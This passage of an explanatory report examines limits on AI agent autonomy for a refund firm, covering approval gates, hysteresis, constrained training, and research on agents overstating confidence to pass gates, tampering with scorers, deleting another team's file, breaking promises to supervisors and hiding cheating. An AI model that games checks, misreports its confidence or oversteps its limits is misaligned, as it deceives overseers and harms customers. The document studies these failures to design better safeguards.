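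Zhang and Zhang prove a general version of this. If an agent can produce the evidence for every step of a ladder, the only guaranteed limit is the top step, even while the agent is near the bottom. A firm can guarantee a lower limit only if some steps need evidence that the agent cannot produce itself, such as an outside audit or a person's signature.

The proof assumes that every consequential action passes through a monitor that the agent cannot alter, and that the monitor never underestimates an action's effects. Real controls can fail to meet these assumptions. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions for human approval, but an audit found that some scripts let actions through when a required component was missing.

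Jarmak also recommends always requiring human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects, even when the agent has a good record. In Jarmak's own system, the agent may restart services without approval, but it needs fresh confirmation for every deletion of a code branch.

### The risk of too much restriction

Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a low fixed ceiling interrupts useful work, though they have not yet measured how often this would happen. This problem is worse if the system can tighten its limits but never loosen them. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose an automatic controller that may keep its current thresholds, tighten them or stop the agent. They rule out automatic loosening because an attacker who could trigger it could disable the protection. They also argue that people can reverse an excessive restriction, whereas the harm from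 stolen data or a completed fraud may be irreversible.

The paper acknowledges that the controller cannot correct its own excessive restrictions. At the refund firm, the weekly monitoring described earlier would produce two or three false alarms a year. If each one returned a band to staff and no band ever became autonomous again, two false alarms would cut the autonomous share from 90% to 50%.

Restricting autonomy can also carry risks. Returning requests to overloaded staff can increase the number of wrong answers customers receive, and a delayed cancer diagnosis may do permanent harm. Marín and Chaudhary's design includes a separate learning rule that can slowly relax some thresholds, and the design penalises a false block twice as heavily as a missed anomaly. They have not tested how these parts work together.

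A fixed ceiling on authority still allows reduced authority to be restored. Both Zhang and Zhang's design and Shajari's allow this, below the ceiling, when new evidence supports it. The ceiling protects the firm against the worst losses, while restoration prevents every false alarm from reducing authority permanently. The ceiling must still be high enough for ordinary work, and someone must be responsible for reviewing it.

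Zhang and Zhang also describe the opposite problem, in which an agent's authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there because favourable evidence accumulates and does not expire. They suggest withdrawing permissions that the agent has not used for a set number of steps. This lowers everyday exposure but not the worst possible loss, because the agent can earn the permissions back.

### Preventing rapid switching

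Promotion should usually be slower than demotion, because waiting for more evidence takes staff time, while continuing with a faulty system harms customers. If both rules use the same cut-off, a class close to the limit will keep switching. Suppose the firm audits 300 cases of a class every two weeks, automates the class after three errors or fewer, and returns it to staff after four or more. With a true error rate of 1%, the class would switch between automation and staff about 12 times a year by chance.

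Hysteresis prevents frequent changes of autonomy level by using different cut-offs for promotion and demotion. If promotion required no errors and demotion required at least eight, the same class would change level about once every two years. However, the firm would respond more slowly to a real rise in errors. If the error rate jumped to 3%, the firm would have only about a two-thirds chance of demoting the class after the next 300 audits. A betting-account alarm can run alongside the rule to catch such jumps sooner.

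A cool-down period is a minimum wait between a demotion and the next promotion. The Digital Apprentice has no such wait. However, its demotion trigger uses a rate, so one bad output does not cause a demotion, and each return to autonomy needs a new authorisation. The refund firm might require 30 days at the lower level and double the wait after a second demotion.

Before promoting the class again, the firm should know what caused the errors and have tested the fix on the cases that went wrong. A clean month under human review is not enough to show that the problem is fixed, because a fraud ring may leave when staff start examining its claims and come back when automation resumes.

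### Keeping people able to take over

Demotion works only if people can still do the work. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, warn that manual alternatives and unwritten knowledge decay as automation spreads. They call the accumulated risk automation debt, and measure it for a process as:

ρ = minutes of work in automated steps / minutes of work in all steps

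A score of 0.80 or more triggers a warning, unless regulation requires a person at some step. For example, a loan process with all five steps automated scores 1.00 and triggers the warning. If a person supervises the underwriting step because regulation requires it, the score falls to 0.80, which still meets the threshold, but the exemption cancels the warning.

The exemption is too generous. A process with 99 automated minutes and a legally required one-minute signature would score 0.99 and trigger no warning, although signing a form does little to preserve anyone's ability to assess a loan. Experts at Santander's AI lab chose the 0.80 threshold, and a study comparing the wider method with past automation decisions has no results yet.

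The measure can also miss the loss of a particular skill. Suppose the refund firm's staff would need two minutes for each request in bands A and B, five in band C and 12 in band D. Automating bands A to C would cover 90% of requests but only 65% of the work, so the measure would not trigger a warning. Yet staff would never handle an ordinary request, and new employees would learn only from the hardest ones.

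Jarmak advises setting aside practice time for the people expected to handle rare failures. The classic warning about lost skills comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial automation, and Jarmak notes that applying it to software review is an analogy. The refund firm could provide this practice by sending staff 100 randomly chosen band A requests a day, which would lower the autonomous share by only one percentage point. If staff decided these requests without seeing the model's answers, their decisions would also help the firm estimate the model's error rate.

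## How the limits interact with the system's own objectives

So far, the limits have not affected the answers and scores that the refund firm's model produces. But developers train many systems, AI agents especially, by rewarding some outcomes more than others. If a limit on autonomy keeps such a system from getting its reward, the system may learn to get past the limit instead of working within it.

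### Penalty, constraint and gate

A developer can build a limit into the reward, into the training procedure, or outside the system. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each error. A training constraint caps the average harm, and the training procedure finds the penalty needed to meet that cap. A gate blocks or escalates individual actions, regardless of the objective the system has learned.

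| Place of the limit | What it controls | What a new limit requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | The price of an error | Retraining | A large enough gain outweighs it |
| Constraint during training | Average harm on the training cases | Retraining | Single cases and new conditions can exceed it |
| Gate outside the system | Each action that passes through it | A new threshold | The system may learn to get past it |

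Suppose an agent earns one point for finishing a task and loses five for using a forbidden tool. If checks catch one misuse in ten, the expected penalty is half a point, so the agent gains by using the tool whenever it can't finish the task otherwise. A training constraint has the same weakness, because it caps only the harm that the checks detect.

Lagrangian training, a common way to impose a constraint, adjusts the price of errors as it goes. After each round of training, it updates the multiplier λ:

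new λ = old λ + η(errors − limit), but never below zero

Suppose the refund firm trains its gate this way, with a limit of 50 expected errors a day. The gate earns one point for each request it automates and loses λ points for each error, so it automates a request when the chance of error is below 1/λ. With a step size η of 0.05 and λ starting at zero, training goes as follows.

| Round | λ | Bands automated | Expected errors |
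|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | All | 245 |
| 2 to 8 | 9.75 rising to 23.25 | A, B and C | 95 |
| 9 | 25.5 | A and B | 35 |
| 10 | 24.75 | A, B and C | 95 |
| 11 to 13 | 27 falling to 25.5 | A and B | 35 |
| 14 | 24.75 | A, B and C | 95 |

The last four rounds then repeat indefinitely. They average exactly 50 errors and an autonomous share of 78.75%, the most that a cap on the average allows. But λ rises only while the gate is breaking the limit, so the first eight rounds produce 910 errors instead of the permitted 400. The 510 extra errors are harmless in a simulator but would harm customers if each round were a day of live decisions. Halving the step size would roughly double this excess.

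The firm also deploys one gate, not the average of several. If it stopped training after round 14, its gate would make 95 errors a day. A finer risk score would make the swings smaller, but the firm would still have to test the final gate separately.

Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces violations during learning by limiting how far each update can move the policy. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes it as giving a safety guarantee for each update. The guarantee applies to expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed the limit.

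Safe RLHF, a 2024 method for constraining language models, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then rewards helpful answers while capping expected harm. Lovén and colleagues point out that this cap restricts what the model does but not how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model could satisfy the cap and still give a gate useless confidence figures.

A gate is easier to change than either kind of training. Chen argues that training is expensive and hard to revise once a system is in use, whereas an operator can recalibrate and audit a gate for each contract. If the refund firm's limit became stricter, the firm could lower the threshold the same day.

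Blocking an action doesn't remove the tendency that produced it, and other agents may copy the attempt. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among those that saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. A firm with several agents should therefore keep blocked actions out of any record that the other agents read.

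### Why overstating confidence can pay

Some gates rely on the agent's own statement of how likely it is to succeed. Lovén and colleagues study what happens when the agent's reward depends both on the accuracy of that statement and on acting without approval. In simplified form, the agent receives

w_C × (accuracy score) + w_A × (task reward, if the gate approves)

The weights w_C and w_A determine how much calibration and autonomy count. The accuracy score is the Brier score, defined here as the negative of the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

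On its own, the Brier score gives an agent the lowest average penalty when it states its true chance of success. If that chance is 0.8, stating 0.8 brings an average penalty of 0.16, and stating 0.9 brings 0.17. But suppose the gate approves only actions with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. An agent that states 0.8 has to ask a person and gets no reward for autonomy. If it states 0.9 instead, it loses an extra 0.01 times w_C on average and gains the whole autonomy reward. If the task reward is 1, overstating confidence increases the agent's average total reward whenever w_A is more than 1% of w_C.

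In general, for a task reward R, true probability p and approval bar b, overstating pays when

w_A × R > w_C × (b − p)²

Squaring makes the penalty for small overstatements very small. With w_A at 4% of w_C, the system gains by overstating on any task with a true probability between 0.7 and 0.9. At 25%, this range starts at 0.4.

The operator can respond by raising the bar. Lovén and colleagues show that if every task has the same reward and the operator knows the weights, the best bar is the true probability the operator requires plus √(w_A R / w_C). The gate then approves exactly the right tasks, even though many of the reports are false. But no bar can be higher than 1, so the stricter the limit, the smaller the autonomy reward needed to make the correction fail. If the refund firm wanted to automate only requests with at least a 96% chance of a right answer, the correction would work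 only while w_A was at most 0.16% of w_C. With a larger autonomy reward, some unsafe requests would get through even if the gate required a stated confidence of 100%.

### What the trilemma rules out

Under the trilemma, if some of the most useful actions have a chance of success below the bar, no agent can always choose the most useful action, always report its true chance of success and always act without approval. When an agent chooses one of these actions and reports honestly, its reported chance is below the bar, so the gate does not let it act without approval.

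Put this way, the theorem is nearly true by definition, because an honest agent can't get approval for work it isn't reliable enough to do alone. The calculation of when overstating benefits the agent is more informative, because it shows which of the three properties is likely to be lost in training.

Under a fixed bar, an agent can have any two of three properties: choosing the best action, reporting its confidence honestly, and always acting alone. An agent that chooses the best action and reports honestly must sometimes ask permission. One that chooses the best action and always acts alone must sometimes overstate its confidence. One that reports honestly and always acts alone must replace difficult actions with safer ones, as when a refund agent offers a small credit because it is unsure about a full refund. This last option works only if every task has a safe action.

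The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success and the operator does not. It defines calibration more strictly than usual, requiring the stated confidence to be right for each task, not just on average. If an agent has a 99% chance of success on half its tasks and 85% on the other half, it could state 92% every time, pass an ordinary calibration check, and get every task over a 90% bar.

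Audits can reveal that an agent overstates its success rate, but halving the overstatement roughly quadruples the number of audited tasks needed. A test with a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting the overstatement needs about 100 audited tasks if the agent states a 90% success rate but succeeds 80% of the time. It needs about 3,600 if the agent states 96% but succeeds 95% of the time.

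The agent need not plan a deception for this to happen. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how an honest agent's reports vary, a standard training method pushes those reports upwards for any positive autonomy reward. The exception they identify is a sharp bar, where a learner that tries only small changes may remain honest because a slight overstatement that stays below the bar earns nothing.

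### The 540-configuration experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested the theory by selecting among a model's answers instead of training the model. They had Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, generate up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and programming, and kept the answer with the highest combined score for calibration and autonomy. They measured confidence by the average probability the model gave to the words it produced. They tested 540 configurations, combining six limits on the number of candidate answers, six autonomy weights, three approval bars and five random seeds.

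With 32 candidates and no autonomy reward, selection cut the average Brier penalty by 50% compared with taking a single answer. Setting the autonomy weight at four times the calibration weight made the penalty 41% higher than with no autonomy reward. On questions where the model's accuracy was below a bar of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence from 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 18.6% of the unselected answers. All five predictions held, and held again on two other small models, although the researchers had revised the tests for two of the predictions after first specifying them.

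The results confirm the calculated incentive, but the researchers built that incentive into the selection rule instead of training a model under it. The experiment therefore can't show how quickly real agents would learn to overstate. The selection rule also used the correct answers, which no gate has when it decides.

An abandoned version of the experiment is more worrying for anyone who plans to use stated confidence. The model said it was 100% confident in 93% of the selected answers and 95% confident in the rest, whether or not they were right, so a gate that required 90% confidence would have approved all of them.

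### Commitment and separate scorers

Lovén and colleagues offer two remedies, both of which require giving up full autonomy. In the first, commitment, the operator fixes in advance which tasks the agent may handle alone, and the agent passes the rest to a trusted delegate. The refund firm might let its agent pay claims under $50 for parcels that the courier has confirmed as lost, because the agent can't change the claim amount or the courier's confirmation. The remedy preserves the quality of the work only if the delegate is competent. That is a large assumption, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The operator also needs a way to enforce the commitment, because the agent would still gain by breaking it.

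The other remedy uses separate models for acting and reporting. One chooses the action, and the other, the critic, estimates the action's chance of success. The critic is rewarded only for accuracy, so overstating that chance does not increase its reward. The proof assumes that the critic has all the information about the task that the acting model has.

Small errors by the critic affect safety more than they affect its accuracy score. A critic whose estimates are typically two percentage points off loses only about 0.0004 on the Brier score. But if many tasks lie within two points of the bar, it may wrongly approve many of them. The firm should therefore audit tasks near the bar instead of relying on the critic's average score.

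The trilemma's incentive to overstate arises only when the gate relies on the agent's own report and the agent gains from autonomy. It would not affect the refund firm's risk score if the firm trained the score only to predict errors. It also would not affect an agent that received the same reward whether it acted alone or asked a person. Such an agent might ask too often. The firm could discourage this by reducing its reward for each question, but that would bring back a small reward for autonomy.

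A separate scorer removes the acting model's incentive to misreport a number, but the model may still influence the gate in other ways. If its reward depends on approval, it may learn to omit a risk from its plan or to word the plan so that the scorer rates it favorably. The scorer should therefore read the proposed command and the state of the files or accounts it affects, not just the model's description. The acting model's training should also exclude the scorer's verdict where possible.

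Setting the threshold from audited outcomes, as Learn then Test does, gives partial protection even when the agent scores itself. If the agent reports a 90% chance of success both for tasks that succeed 90% of the time and for tasks that succeed 80% of the time, the audits measure their combined error rate, and the gate rejects the whole group if that rate is too high. Overstated scores then lower the autonomous share instead of breaking the error limit. This protection lasts only until further training changes the scores the agent reports.

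### When the autonomous share becomes the target

Managers respond to incentives too. A firm can raise the autonomous share without improving its decisions, but it may be tempted to tie a bonus or a supplier's fee to the share because it is easy to count.

One way to raise the autonomous share is to discourage escalation. Suppose the refund firm makes escalated customers wait so long that 500 of the 2,500 give up each day. If the firm counts only completed requests, its autonomous share rises from 75% to 79%.

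Redefining errors can have a larger effect. If the firm counted a decision as wrong only after a successful complaint, and a quarter of errors led to one, automating everything would produce 245 real errors a day but about 61 recorded ones. The recorded rate of 0.61% would satisfy a 1% limit, and the firm could report an autonomous share of 100%.

The share also favours easy cases, because a decision that saves staff two minutes counts as much as one that saves 20. Suppose staff need two minutes for a request in band A or B and 20 minutes for one in band C, and the firm may make up to 50 errors a day.

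| Objective | Requests automated | Autonomous share | Expected errors | Staff hours saved a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | A, B and 375 from C | 78.75% | 50 | 375 |
| Most staff time saved | A and 1,000 from C | 60% | 50 | 500 |

The firm would save a third more staff time by automating fewer requests, but a manager whose pay depends on the autonomous share would have a reason to automate more.

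Maximising value is better in principle, but value is harder to measure. Staff time is only part of it, since customers also gain from quick answers and lose from wrong ones. Whoever estimates the minutes saved can also inflate them. The firm could time a random sample of reviews and have someone outside the automation team set the values. The autonomous share would still be worth reporting, as long as its definition stayed the same from year to year.

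Choosing a supplier can reward overconfidence even if nobody trained for it. Suppose several models are equally accurate and rank requests equally well, and the gate automates any request with a stated confidence of at least 96%. A firm that buys the model with the largest autonomous share will buy the one that overstates its confidence most. The experiment by Lovén and colleagues is closer to this situation than to training, because they also picked the best-scoring option from a fixed set. A fair comparison would set each model's threshold so that all of them have the same audited error rate, and then compare their autonomous shares.

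### Whether current models pursue the score

Incentives would be less of a concern if models followed the stated rules even when breaking them raised their scores. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

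The rates below come from the tracker and from a Ukrainian news report on it, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
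| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A firm's choice of model can therefore matter a lot. But small differences mean little, because a 7.5-percentage-point change in a single scenario would account for the gap between Astra and Sol. The rates also depend on the opportunities Gray Swan built into its scenarios, so a firm can't use them as error rates for its own work.

These rates also don't show how much cheating an outside gate would stop. A gate could recognise the deletion of another team's file as irreversible and escalate it, but tampering with a scorer might look like an ordinary edit. The published rates don't show whether agents overstate their confidence to avoid asking a person, which the trilemma predicts they will do.

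The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, as it reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, five models attempted to cheat in between 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of their 475 runs each, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. The models in Gray Swan's list are newer, but the tests differ too much to show whether cheating has declined. Cheating is also difficult to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants exploits whose use a program can detect.

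The British tests are most relevant to gates that rely on an agent's own account. CyberScoop reports that the models did not acknowledge their cheating, and that fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case, so a separate scorer that relies on that reasoning would also miss some.

Cheating rates can't show why a model broke a rule. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether models do what their developers want or what they believe is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their work. Both motives lead to the same behaviour when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers had to create cases where the two conflict.

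Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in one training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were reversed. They put these claims in training documents because a model may recognise a claim in its instructions as a test.

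Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of promises the copies broke.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
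| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern. The pattern also held for harmless choices of programming style, where the late version favoured the grader's supposed taste over that of users or leadership more than the early version did. In separate tests on an open model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

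The promise in this experiment is much like a limit on autonomy, because it forbids the agent from using a tool even when using it would finish the task. The late version mostly kept the promise when it believed honesty was rewarded and mostly broke it when it believed the opposite. A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions may therefore fail when the agent expects a better score for ignoring it. A gate that withholds the tool would work regardless of what the agent expects.

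The evidence comes from one training run of one model family and from short programming tasks. The versions tested had no safety training, so the rates do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers also had to adjust the documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, and the extra training may have changed the models in other ways. None of the tests rewarded autonomy itself. If a grader rewarded asking for help, the same tendency could make an agent escalate too much.

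The findings also complicate promotion tests. An agent that behaves well because it expects someone to grade it could pass a month of full review and behave differently once review stops. The agent's inputs should therefore not reveal which cases the refund firm randomly audits after promotion.
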